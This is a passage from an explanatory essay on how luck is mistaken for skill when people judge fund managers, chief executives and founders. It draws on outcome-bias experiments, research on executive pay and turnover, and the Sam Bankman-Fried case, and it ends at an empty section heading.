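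After costs, investors in the funds as a group earned roughly 1% a year less than the benchmarks. Few funds had results good enough to suggest that the manager's skill covered the costs. When Fama and French added the costs back, the best funds did better than luck alone would predict, and the worst did worse. Some managers therefore appear to have skill, but it is hard to tell which ones. A manager whose true average return beats the market by 2% a year, with yearly results that typically vary by 6% around that average, needs 36 years for the difference to reach two standard errors.

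A fund manager has little influence over the companies in the fund, whereas a chief executive can change what a company does. Researchers have tried to measure chief executives' effect by calculating how much of the variation in company performance coincides with changes of chief executive. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that the usual method attributes much random variation to chief executives. If a company had three chief executives over fifteen years, each serving for five, and its profits varied purely at random, the averages for the three periods would still differ. On average those differences would account for 2/14 of the variation, so a researcher would credit about 14% to chief executives who had no effect.

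Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that chief executives' effect is real and much larger than chance. They preferred multilevel models, which estimate how much the averages would differ through noise and attribute only the excess to chief executives. Fitza answered in the same journal that most of the effect was still due to chance. The question is difficult partly because good and bad years come in runs. Five years of high oil prices can coincide with one person's term, and a model that treats each year as a separate draw will count that run as more than noise.

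Even a large effect of chief executives on company results would not show how skilled they are. A chief executive who stakes the company on one enormous acquisition that nobody else would have made will strongly affect its results, whether or not the acquisition was a good idea. If several chief executives do this at the same odds, the winners and the losers will both increase the measured effect, even though they differ only in luck.

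### Founders who try again

The most direct evidence about founders comes from those who start more than one company. Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner, Josh Lerner and David Scharfstein (2010) studied founders of venture-backed companies and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before had about a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with roughly 20% for first-time founders and for those who had failed before.

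This is evidence that one success is not pure luck, but it still leaves a lot of room for luck. Suppose each founder has a fixed probability of success, these probabilities average 20%, and the rise to 30% after one success is entirely due to skill. The probabilities must then have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and differences between founders explain one eighth of the variance in who succeeds. Luck accounts for the other seven eighths by the measure F. If the probabilities also follow a beta distribution, a common statistical assumption, a founder with two successes out of two would have a 38% chance the next time, and one with three out of three would have a 44% chance.

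The same assumptions imply that founders who failed should do slightly worse than first-timers, at 17.5%. They did no worse, which may be because they learned something from failing or because investors back only the more promising of those who have failed.

Gompers and colleagues found that timing was an important part of the pattern. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had picked a good industry and year the first time tended to do so again, which looks like skill. They also later did better than others in the same industry. Gompers and colleagues suggest that suppliers and customers are more willing to commit to someone with a reputation for good timing. If so, part of the rise from 20% to 30% comes from the reputation founders gained through their first success, and even the one-eighth share for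 skill is too high.

Research on venture investors gives more support to this second explanation. Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson (2020) found that each additional public offering among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted a rate of public offerings up to 8% higher among its later investments, although the advantage faded with time. The early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, which the firms did not keep doing. They kept an advantage through better access, moving into later funding rounds and larger groups of investors, where they could choose from more promising companies. A venture firm's lasting record of success can therefore begin with luck.

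A company's survival is just as ambiguous. The failure rate of firms first rises with age and then falls, and the usual explanation is that survivors learn from their mistakes. Liu and Tsay point out that a simple random process produces the same pattern. If each firm's resources rise and fall by chance and firms close when they run out, those that were lucky early build up reserves that make them less likely to fail later. Older firms then fail less often even though none of them has learned anything. Founders may still learn, but a company's long survival is weak evidence that they did.

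### One company is close to one trial

A founder makes thousands of decisions over twenty years, but most of the results depend on the same product, market and early growth. A company with a huge user base can survive several poor decisions, while one that launched two years too late may fail despite good ones. A founder's record is less extreme than the perfect records in the earlier fifty-game example, but it contains far fewer independent trials than decisions.

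The studies of repeat founders are also limited because they count any company that goes public as a success, whether it is then worth $200 million or $200 billion. They can show that successful founders are somewhat better than average at building a company that goes public, but they provide almost no evidence about why one such company becomes a thousand times more valuable than another. Success on that larger scale gives a person unusual power, but too few people have achieved it even once for any study to compare how often they repeat it.

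Someone who knows only that a founder built one enormously successful company can reasonably estimate that the founder is more able than the average founder, by an uncertain and probably modest amount. More detail can change that estimate a great deal. A second success in an unrelated industry, with new colleagues and little help from the first fortune, would be much closer to an independent test of ability. So would a long list of forecasts that the founder wrote down in advance, including the wrong ones.

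## Do people judge decisions by their results even when they know the odds?

One great success should raise an observer's opinion of a founder, but only modestly. It is hard to check whether observers of real careers overreact, because nobody knows exactly how much they should have learned from the success. Psychologists and economists have therefore designed cases in which the result gives no information about the decision, so it should not change the judge's opinion at all.

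### What the judge has to know

Baron and Hershey divide information into what only the decision-maker knows, what only the judge knows, and what both know. To show outcome bias, an experiment must tell the judge everything the decision-maker knew, plus how things turned out. Otherwise the judge could reasonably use the result to infer what else the decision-maker knew. With that information, the judge should rate a decision that ended in a near miss the same as an identical one that ended in disaster.

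The experimenter also has to state the odds, because people misremember them. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described events to people and asked how probable various outcomes had been. People who had heard what happened gave that outcome a higher probability, even when he asked them to answer as someone who had not heard. Someone shows this hindsight bias if they learn that the bypass patient died and decide that the risk must have been more like 30% than 8%. Outcome bias is thinking less of the decision because the man died, even while accepting the 8%. Outside the laboratory, the effects of the two biases can add together.

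### Surgery, roulette and a mystery deck

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate fifteen medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision to go ahead with the bypass scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the successful version scored 0.70 higher. Students rated the success higher in 44.3% of the 140 pairs, lower in 9.3%, and the same in the rest. Because each student saw both versions, many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect.

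The experimenters asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

Students might still have suspected that the physician knew something more about the patient. The effect was smaller, at 0.48, when the patient made the decision himself. To remove the suspicion entirely, Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. His decision to gamble received a rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

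The subjects also judged the decision by what the man had missed. They rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. An executive who turns down a risky investment may likewise be judged more harshly when a rival makes it and gets rich.

Two further experiments relate more closely to who gets power. In one, 29 subjects predicted how competent each physician would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, as if patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. The instructions said that someone else performed the operation, so the physician's surgical skill could not affect the result. Physicians whose patients did well still scored slightly higher, by 3.4 points, even when the analysis excluded the four subjects who thought or suspected that results should count. Some participants defended the difference by treating luck as a lasting trait.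 One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

In the other experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing decks of cards on behalf of them both. Each would get $20 for every red card the classmate drew. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck held fewer red cards than black, but it was a mistake after a red card. A classmate who lost both times had therefore made a better decision than one who won both times.

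The students preferred the winner. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that classmate make their next choices and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey think the main cause is a useful rule that people apply too widely. Bad results often come from bad decisions, so people learn to judge decisions by their results and keep doing so even when that reason no longer applies. They also tested whether a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm, as when a patient's death during surgery makes the risk of operating seem more important. This happened in only some of their cases and could not explain the whole effect.

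### The bypass case with 692 people

A sample of 20 students gives only a rough idea of how large the bias is. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants and registered their plan in advance. Each participant read only one version and had to correctly answer questions about the 8% death rate and the outcome before rating the decision.

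The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient decided, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. On average, people still thought the decision was correct after the man died, but they were much less sure.

Aiyer and colleagues also found a gap of 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Only 44 people said this, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most participants thought that outcomes should count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale, whereas seven of the eight students in 1988 had thought they should not. For most people in the replication, the effect was therefore consistent with their stated belief about how to judge decisions, though decision theorists would say that belief is mistaken.

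Participants also held the decision-maker more responsible for a success (6.0 on a seven-point scale) than for a death (5.5). If that extends to business, lucky executives would get more credit than unlucky ones get blame. But Aiyer and colleagues used a single medical story, and because no group rated the decision without learning its outcome, their data can't show whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

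### Paying for luck

People might judge more carefully when their own money depends on it. Economists have tested this by pairing a principal, who delegates a decision, with an agent, who makes it. In a laboratory in Tilburg, 134 students played five rounds in fixed pairs. The agent divided the principal's 100 points between a safe option and a risky one, which had a one in three chance of gaining 250% and otherwise lost everything put into it. The principal saw how much the agent had risked and could then pay a bonus of up to 100 points from a separate fund.

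Principals who set the bonus after learning the result paid an average of 28.8 points for a success and 10.5 for a failure. Those who had to set it beforehand paid about 19 points whether the investment later succeeded or failed. Principals had a reason to reward the choices they wanted repeated, because the same agent would invest for them again, but many based the bonus on luck.

The bonuses also favoured agents who took larger risks. Each extra point at risk added about 0.46 points to the bonus after a success but made no clear difference after a failure. An agent who risked ten more of the principal's points could therefore expect a bonus about 1.5 points larger, while the principal bore any loss. Outcome bias in this setting rewarded lucky agents and also gave every agent a reason to take more risk.

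A principal who has just won money may simply want to share it. The same researchers therefore asked 297 people online to rate a fictional financial adviser, with no bonus to pay. They rated the decision and the outcome separately, and some never learned the outcome. Compared with the ratings from this uninformed group, learning of a success raised ratings of the decision more than learning of a failure lowered them.

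In a third experiment, in Heidelberg, principals first told their agents which of five investment strategies they wanted, from very conservative to aggressive. They were more satisfied with agents who had ignored the request and got lucky than with agents who had followed it and been unlucky. Average satisfaction was 1.1 and 0.6 respectively, on a scale where 0 is neutral.

In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) studied effort instead of investment. In their experiment, the principal wins $6 if a die lands on one of her winning numbers. She starts with one such number, and the agent can use his own money to buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. After seeing how many he bought, she can take up to $4 from him, paying 25 cents for each dollar she takes.

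Principals punished stinginess. When they saw the roll before deciding, each additional number that the agent had bought reduced the punishment by 36 cents. A winning roll reduced it by 67 cents, about as much as buying two more numbers. When principals had to decide before they saw the roll, each number bought reduced the punishment by 57 cents. This suggests that people pay less attention to what the agent did when they can see the result, although the difference between 36 and 57 cents is only weakly significant.

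Disappointment could explain some of this, since a losing principal has less money and someone to blame. Brownback and Kuhn therefore let 99 outsiders decide the punishment and pay for it themselves. The outsiders had nothing to gain from the roll, but they still gave luck as much weight relative to effort as the principals did.

Another 100 outsiders saw how many numbers an agent had bought in one round and whether the principal won. They then guessed how many the agent bought on average over all thirteen rounds, and earned a dollar if they came within 0.1. A winning roll raised their guesses by 0.16 numbers, about a third as much as seeing the agent buy one more number. They had treated the roll of a die as slight evidence of the agent's generosity, which is the same mistake as taking a founder's luck for lasting talent.

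Few principals protected themselves from the bias. Brownback and Kuhn let some of them keep the roll hidden until they had decided on the punishment. About 90% looked before deciding when it was free, and 30% did so even when it cost them 25 cents. Agents seem to have understood the bias better. When they controlled what the principal saw, they revealed 85% of the winning rolls and 46% of the losing ones. If executives are similarly selective about their results, outsiders will see a larger share of lucky outcomes than the executives actually had.

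The stakes in these experiments were a few dollars or euros, and most judgements took moments. A board that spends months choosing a chief executive has more reason to be careful, but the role of chance in a candidate's record is harder to see than in a game of roulette.

### Bonuses for the worse choice

More recent experiments test whether outcome bias can make people reward a choice that they would not make themselves. The payoffs below come from the plan for one of them, *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025). The agent chooses an option for the principal, and then one of three equally likely states occurs.

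| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better option | £19.98 | £10.76 | £1.54 |
| Worse option | £1.09 | £19.53 | £10.31 |

The better option offers the same three prizes as the worse one, with 45 pence added to each, so nobody who prefers more money should want the worse option. But the worse option pays more in two of the three states. A principal who gives a bonus whenever the agent's option paid more will therefore reward the worse choice twice as often as the better one.

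Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, found that principals did create this incentive, even though they could see what the agent had chosen. Most agents foresaw it, but only the more strategically sophisticated tended to respond by choosing the worse option. Loewenfeld's statistical model suggests that there were two types of principal, one that judged entirely by results and one that ignored them, and that the less cognitively sophisticated were more biased. If that is right, the averages in other experiments may include many people with no bias at all, and how much results affect a judgment would depend heavily on who makes it.

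The 2025 experiment, which aimed for 880 participants, gave principals a summary of the incentives they had created and let them revise their bonuses. This should help show whether they were rewarding results by mistake or on purpose. Loewenfeld's registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (2025), lists the trial as completed but included no results when last updated in February 2026.

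Brownback (2025) registered a project, *Outcome bias*, to test whether a lucky result changes how principals see an agent in other domains. In one test, principals pick an agent for an unrelated task, which is close to what happens when a successful founder gets a new job or a seat on a public body. The project has no published results yet.

### When results are good evidence

People judging a decision usually do not know what the decision-maker knew, so it would be foolish for them to ignore the result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weight the result should have.

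Suppose a board is considering an executive and knows only that their last large acquisition paid off. Of all executives, 30% are good judges of acquisitions and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 40% of the time. If 100 executives make one deal each, 18 of the 30 good judges succeed, and so do 28 of the other 70. An executive whose deal succeeded therefore has an 18/46, or 39%, chance of being a good judge, up from 30%. For an executive whose deal failed, the chance is 12/54, or 22%.

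So the board is right to prefer the successful executive if it has nothing else to go on, but the advantage is small. The successful executive's next deal has a 48% chance of paying off, compared with 44% for the unsuccessful executive's. Almost any solid information about how they reached their decisions could be a better guide.

The size of the revision depends on how much more likely a good judge is to succeed than a poor one. If poor judges take wilder gambles, like the volatile performers in the earlier example, a spectacular success may not justify any upward revision. A success also doesn't justify an upward revision if the board already knows everything the executive knew, as in the experiments.

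This defence works much better against the medical experiments than against those that used a roulette wheel or a die. A real physician who has examined a patient usually knows more than an average death rate, and Baron and Hershey accept that their subjects may not have believed what they were told.

Rewarding results can also make sense as a way to encourage effort when an owner can't watch a manager work, even if it doesn't help identify skill. But Brownback and Kuhn point out that, according to economic theory, an owner who can see the manager's effort should pay for that instead, because paying for results then exposes the manager to needless risk and weakens the incentive to work hard.

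The experiments show that many people react to a result when they should not react at all. They don't measure how much people overreact when some reaction is justified, as it is for a board that lacks some of the information behind a decision. Researchers who look for outcome bias in football or executive pay face this problem, so they must first work out what the coach or the board could legitimately have learned from the result.

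## Do organisations and investors give power to people whose gambles paid off?

Football offers an unusually clean test, because a ball that hits the goalpost can go in or bounce away depending on a few centimetres that no player controls. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared shots of both kinds from European league matches. They report in The Conversation that 2,387 went in off the post or crossbar and 10,679 bounced away. They matched the goals with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot. The scorers had performed no better on average than the players who missed, so anyone judging skill should have rated both groups the same.

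Sports journalists and fans gave the scorers higher ratings. Coaches gave them significantly more playing time in the next match, and Gauriot and Page could not explain this by better expected performance. According to a University of Technology Sydney announcement (2019), a lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the result and the player was up-and-coming rather than established. Coaches could learn almost nothing about either kind of player from these goals, although they can reasonably learn more from one match about a newcomer than about a veteran.

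Playing time depends on more than a coach's opinion of a player. A goal helps the team to win, and a coach who likes to keep a winning side together might pick the scorer again without thinking any more highly of him. This explains the ratings less well, because they are supposed to be about the individual. Players may also get unequal credit for luck. In *Skin Tone Penalties*, Woo-Mora and Kamel (2026) similarly compared narrow goals with narrow misses, and found that scoring raised the ratings of light-skinned players significantly more than those of darker-skinned players.

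A small advantage can affect a whole career. Gauriot and Page cite a 2018 study of young researchers in the Netherlands by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt. Researchers who just qualified for a grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who just missed it, although they did not publish more in the following years. Those who missed out also applied for less funding afterwards, so committees overrating the winners was only part of the reason.

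### Pay for oil prices and tax cuts

Company boards have more time than football coaches, and more expert advice. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested whether they reward chief executives for luck, which they define as changes in a company's performance that shareholders can observe and the chief executive can't influence. For an oil company, performance can be written as

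performance = executive's contribution + effect of the oil price + other noise.

In the simplest economic theory, the board should subtract the effect of the oil price before it sets pay. Leaving it in makes the executive's income riskier without giving the executive any extra reason to work hard.

Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated how much the oil price moved the results of the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994, then measured how pay responded to those movements alone. Pay rose by about 0.38% when shareholder wealth rose by 1% for any reason, and by about 0.35% when the oil price caused the 1% rise. When performance was measured by accounting profits, pay responded more strongly to luck than to performance in general, but the margin of error was so wide that the two effects could have been equal.

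They got similar results for 792 large corporations between 1984 and 1991, using two other kinds of luck. These were exchange rates, which affect how much competition an industry faces from imports, and the average performance of the other companies in the industry. Salaries and bonuses also rose with luck, so the increase in pay did not come only from share options, which gain value automatically when the share price goes up.

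Boards may know that their chief executive was lucky, even though paying for luck looks like outcome bias. Bertrand and Mullainathan favour an explanation they call skimming, in which chief executives largely control their own pay and take more in good years because shareholders are then less likely to object. They found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%, which supports this explanation. If skimming is the main cause, executives profit from luck without anyone mistaking it for skill.

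Other explanations would make pay for luck reasonable. When oil is expensive, rival companies may offer more for a good oil executive, so the board has to match them. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no clear evidence of this, because pay for luck was no greater in industries where chief executives changed jobs more often. A board might also want to reward an executive for foreseeing the increase in oil prices. But Bertrand and Mullainathan's test measures what happened at the average company, so an executive who responded as everyone else did still got the pay rise. LSE Business Review's *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* describes a theoretical model in which paying for luck can increase profits, but only if good luck today makes good luck tomorrow more likely. High oil prices may meet this condition, since they can last for years.

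That defence doesn't fit one-off windfalls. Andreani, Ellahie and Shivakumar (2025) reused the title *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* for a study of the 2017 US tax law, which cut the tax on company profits from 35% to 21%. The law gave some companies large one-off gains and others large losses. Berkshire Hathaway reported a net benefit of $29 billion, while Citigroup reported a loss of $22.6 billion. The amounts varied widely within industries, so a boom in demand for an industry's executives could not easily explain any link with pay.

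Andreani and colleagues report in *Are CEOs Overpaid?* that chief executives of companies in the top quarter by tax gain earned 8.3% more than those in the bottom quarter, after adjusting for other influences on pay. The difference was about $330,000 for the median chief executive. It occurred mainly where scrutiny was poor, such as at companies with weak boards or few analysts following them. The extra pay did not lead to better results later and had no clear connection with lobbying or the need to keep talented people. Finance chiefs benefited less, and other senior executives and ordinary employees did not benefit.

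Researchers disagree about whether boards also cut pay after bad luck. Andreani and colleagues found no penalty for tax losses. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found a similar pattern in the oil industry, where average pay always rose when the oil price rose but did not always fall when it fell. However, Naveen Daniel, Yuanzhi Li and Lalitha Naveen argued in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* (2020) that rewards and penalties are about equal. According to Drexel University's summary, they could replicate earlier findings of one-sided rewards, but those findings did not hold over a longer period or outside the largest firms. Boards may also find it easier to excuse a one-off tax loss than a bad year for the whole industry.

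The disagreement matters because one-sided rewards encourage gambling. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to raise or lower a company's value by 10%, and the chief executive's pay moves by 0.3% for every 1%. If pay moves in both directions, the gamble does not change average pay. If pay rises after good luck but stays the same after bad luck, the gamble raises pay by 1.5% on average, although shareholders can expect no gain.

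### Keeping the job and getting the next one

Dismissals determine who stays in control of a company. In *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) treated industry and stock market performance as luck. They collected 3,365 departures of chief executives between 1993 and 2009 and classed 875 of them as forced. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of dismissal. A weak stock market also increased it, but by less. They note that earlier studies, using data from the 1970s and 1980s, had found that boards did allow for such shocks.

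A small difference in the yearly risk of dismissal adds up. If chief executives have a 2% chance of dismissal each year in a thriving industry and a 4% chance in a struggling one, 82% of the first group and 66% of the second will avoid dismissal for ten years. A study of only the long-serving chief executives would therefore include a disproportionate number from the thriving industry.

Boards may still have good reasons to act this way. *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010) presents a model in which dismissals after an industry downturn can be efficient. A downturn may change which skills a company needs, and the person who managed its expansion may be the wrong person to manage cuts. If boards were dismissing good executives because they wrongly blamed them for downturns, investors might react worse to dismissals in those periods. In their online appendix, Jenter and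 Kanaan found no difference between share price reactions to dismissals in industry recessions and in booms. This shows only that investors thought the dismissals equally wise in both periods, so it doesn't settle the question.

In *Hiring Lucky CEOs*, Amore and Schwenen (2022) followed executives of large US companies from 1992 to 2018 and measured their luck by predicting each company's value from the oil price, economic growth and employment. Luckier chief executives were more likely to move to the top job at another company, and they earned more when they did, mostly in shares and options. Their new companies then performed worse than companies that hired less lucky executives, mainly because sales grew more slowly.

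One would expect this pattern if companies mistook luck for skill when hiring chief executives. But of the 4,210 chief executives who left their posts, only 119 became chief executive of another company in the sample, so a few unusual cases could affect the result. The measure of luck is also rough, because it identifies lucky years better than lucky executives. In any one year, the oil price and the state of the economy are the same for every company, so differences in predicted value between companies come from the other things in the prediction, such as size, profitability, industry and the previous year's value.

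### How promotion contests favour risk-takers

An executive who profits from high oil prices has not necessarily gambled, so the argument about power also requires a link between success and risk-taking. Promotion within companies may provide one. In Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor's model, from *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (2008), several managers compete to become chief executive. The board can't see their ability directly, so it promotes the manager whose project results look best. Overconfident managers underestimate the risk of their projects. Rational managers dislike risk and hold back from it, so the overconfident ones end up with riskier projects and a wider spread of results.

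Suppose ten equally able managers compete for promotion, and one is overconfident. Their results are normally distributed with the same mean, but the overconfident manager's results have twice the standard deviation. That manager comes first about 24% of the time, rather than 10%. If every group of ten contains one such manager and the top performer is promoted, about 24% of those promoted will be overconfident, compared with 10% of the candidates.

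The board in this model makes no mistake, given what it can observe. Shareholders may even benefit, because a risk-averse chief executive will turn down some ventures that would benefit them, and moderate overconfidence counteracts this caution. Severe overconfidence leads to investments that destroy value, and Goel and Thakor predict that boards will dismiss chief executives whose confidence is extremely low or extremely high. In the 2020 study described earlier, overconfident executives were more likely to become chief executive where boards were busy or entrenched, which suggests that poor oversight also plays a part.

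Such a model is hard to test on real careers because outsiders rarely know how much risk a manager was willing to take before becoming chief executive. In the working paper *Toxic Biases in CEO Selection*, Rau, Wu and Ieong (2025) use pollution in the executive's birthplace as a substitute measure. They argue that exposure to toxic chemicals before birth increases a person's willingness to take risks. Few American families knew about the danger before the 1980s, so parents could hardly have avoided it on purpose, and an employer decades later would not know about the exposure either.

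An earlier version, *Toxic Origins, Toxic Decisions*, covered 3,001 US-born chief executives of large companies between 1992 and 2018. Of these, 734 came from counties where, in the year they were born, there was active pollution at a site the government later listed for cleanup under its Superfund programme. Companies were more likely to have promoted these executives from within than to have hired them from outside. Once in office, they held less cash, borrowed more and bought more companies in unrelated industries. Their companies' share prices became more volatile, credit ratings fell and average performance suffered, although a few of them produced exceptional results.

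Rau and colleagues also report that the effects reversed when such a chief executive died suddenly, which suggests that the executive, and not just the type of company, caused them. They think overoptimism fits the pattern better than overconfidence. These executives seem to have expected better average results than they should have, whereas Goel and Thakor's overconfident managers underestimate how widely results can vary.

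Counties with toxic sites differ from other counties in things like industries, schools and incomes. Rau and colleagues adjust for social and economic conditions at birth. They also use instruments, which are factors that should predict exposure but have no other connection with the person's later career. One is the state governor's party during the pregnancy. But governors also affect schools and jobs, which could influence a career regardless of pollution. The choice of instrument has changed since the earlier version, which relied on local birth density.

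Survivorship bias also limits the study, because everyone in it became a chief executive. The data can show that the exposed chief executives were more likely to come from inside the company, but not how many other exposed managers took similar risks and lost their jobs. The study's two versions also describe the years before promotion differently. In the first, the future chief executives ran internal operations more efficiently than others. In the later one, their companies had stretched working capital and expanded capacity, and both changes were reversed after the promotion. If the later account is correct, some of what looked like good management only made the results look better temporarily. The study fits the idea that companies promote risk-takers by accident, but it doesn't measure whether the early results were lucky.

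### Reward for boldness itself

Some people may prefer risk-takers as leaders before any result is known. *No Guts, No Glory?* (van Kleef, Heerdink and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 136 participants in Amsterdam sorted words into categories as quickly as they could. They were faster when risk words shared a key with leader words, and safety words with follower words, than when the pairing was reversed. This shows that participants associated risk with leaders, but they might still prefer a cautious boss.

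The same researchers surveyed 270 Israeli voters three weeks before the September 2019 election, and asked 198 of them afterwards how they had voted. Voters were more likely to support politicians they had earlier described as risk-takers, and saw those politicians as more dominant and more prestigious. It is unclear whether seeing a politician as a risk-taker led to support or the reverse, because existing supporters may describe behaviour as bold that opponents would describe differently.

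Two experiments dealt with this problem by varying how much risk a potential leader took. People were willing to support risk-takers when their group was competing with another group, but not when the groups were cooperating. Van Kleef and colleagues argue that this is because risk-takers seem dominant, and people value dominance in a leader when they have a rival to beat. If this applies outside the laboratory, a company competing with rivals will tend to prefer bolder leaders than it would in calmer times, whether or not their earlier gambles succeeded.

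The first experiment in *Bold or reckless?* allows a direct comparison of reward for boldness and reward for luck. In it, 322 people compared two employees, one who had taken a risk at work and one who had declined to. Participants divided 100 points between the two according to who was more likely to experience each outcome, so a score of 50 means they saw no difference.

| Points given to the risk-taker | After success | After failure |
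|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 79.0 | 55.7 |
| Training for future leaders | 78.8 | 65.1 |
| Losing the job in a downsizing | 27.4 | 54.5 |

Participants expected even failed risk-takers to be ahead of cautious colleagues for promotion, although success made a large difference. In a second experiment, people also thought them more likely to be hired. The main reason was that taking a risk made someone seem decisive and able to act independently, whether or not it paid off.

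The failed risk-taker was also slightly more likely to lose the job. But if the risk succeeds more than about 17% of the time, the average score for downsizing is below 50, so an ambitious employee improves both job security and the chance of promotion by taking it. Failure did more harm when the employee had led a new project. The score for downsizing then rose to 60.8, and the failed risk-taker had no clear advantage for promotion.

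These were short stories about modest failures, and participants predicted what would happen rather than saying whom they would promote. A failure that cost a real company a billion dollars might get a very different response. But the results suggest that a board could ignore luck and still favour people with a large risk appetite, because it likes boldness.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and the 51% bet

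Investors in Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX backed a founder who was open about his appetite for risk. In a December 2020 Twitter thread, he considered a bet with a 10% chance of an enormous gain and said he would stake about half his money, where a standard formula gave a tenth. He reasoned that he planned to give his fortune away, so an extra billion dollars would do about as much good as the first. In a podcast released in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a more extreme bet, with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing the only one. Bankman-Fried accepted, provided the second Earth really doubled the total value, and he was willing to keep playing double or nothing.

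Each bet has a positive expected value, because it multiplies the stake by 1.02 on average (0.51 × 2). The table shows what happens to someone who starts with 1 unit and stakes everything each time.

| Number of bets | Chance of having anything left | Amount held by a survivor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 13% | 8 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |

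The chance of surviving ten bets is 0.51 to the power of ten, or about 1 in 840. The expected value keeps rising only because the rare survivor holds so much. Someone who cares only about expected value should never stop, although playing on makes eventual ruin practically certain. The Kelly criterion, the formula that Bankman-Fried rejected as too cautious, maximises the long-run growth rate of money. For this bet, that means staking 2% of one's money each time, which gives very slow growth but never loses everything.

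Bankman-Fried's actual rise involved more than a run of such bets. His trading firm, Alameda Research, made its early profits partly by buying bitcoin in the United States and selling it at a higher price in Japan, which required organisation and speed more than a taste for gambling. FTX, which he founded in 2019, then grew during a boom in cryptocurrency prices that he had not caused. By the measures used in the studies of executive pay, much of that growth was luck. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in January 2022, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission later said that he had raised more than $1.8 billion from them.

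Boldness seems to have impressed some of those investors. In September 2022 the venture firm Sequoia Capital published a profile of Bankman-Fried, which it later took down. The profile described a call in which he set out a plan for an app that would handle all of a person's money. One partner typed "I LOVE THIS FOUNDER" into the chat. Bankman-Fried turned out to have been playing a video game at the time.

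But an investor can back a gambler without misjudging him. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Sequoia told its own investors that the main fund involved had put less than 3% of its capital into the company, and that the fund's gains on other investments were about fifty times the loss. A fund that spreads its money like this has reason to want founders who take risks that would be foolish for someone with all their money in one venture. Many of FTX's customers lacked this protection because they kept a large part of their savings there.

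In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, after hearing that Alameda had secretly spent billions of dollars of FTX customers' deposits. Investors had therefore relied partly on false information, so their decisions don't show how they would have treated an honest founder who took similar risks. The fraud also let him keep gambling after his own money would have run out, using the deposits of customers who had not agreed to take the risk. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he was willing to flip a coin that would destroy the world if it landed on tails, as long as heads would make the world more than twice as good.

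Before Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, his lawyers argued that customers would probably get their money back, since the bankruptcy team had recovered a great deal and some of FTX's investments had risen in value. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this as a reason for leniency, comparing it to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, wins, and repays the victim with the winnings. He sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

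## Does a lucky success make people take larger risks?

A bold leader may always have taken large risks and won a contest that favoured people who did, or may have been more careful before winning. Sam Bankman-Fried's public explanation of his betting rules can't show which happened in his case, because he was already rich when he gave it.

If selection alone explains why successful leaders take large risks, winners should be no bolder than people who made the same bets and lost, and further successes should not make them bolder. If success changes people, winners and losers who were once equally bold will come to differ, and a leader's cautious record from ten years ago is a poor guide to what they will do next.

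The remedies also differ. A board worried about selecting risk-takers can screen candidates more carefully, but this won't help if success itself makes people take larger risks. The board would then need to limit what its chief executive can do after a run of successes, or give them less reason for pride, which is one argument for choosing leaders partly by lottery.

The amount at stake can be a misleading measure of boldness. Suppose a founder puts an entire fortune of $100,000 into a first company, and years later puts $50 million out of $1 billion into another. The second bet is 500 times as large, but it risks 5% of the founder's wealth instead of all of it. Evidence that success makes people bolder has to show that they stake a larger share of what they have or accept worse odds.

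### Taking the credit

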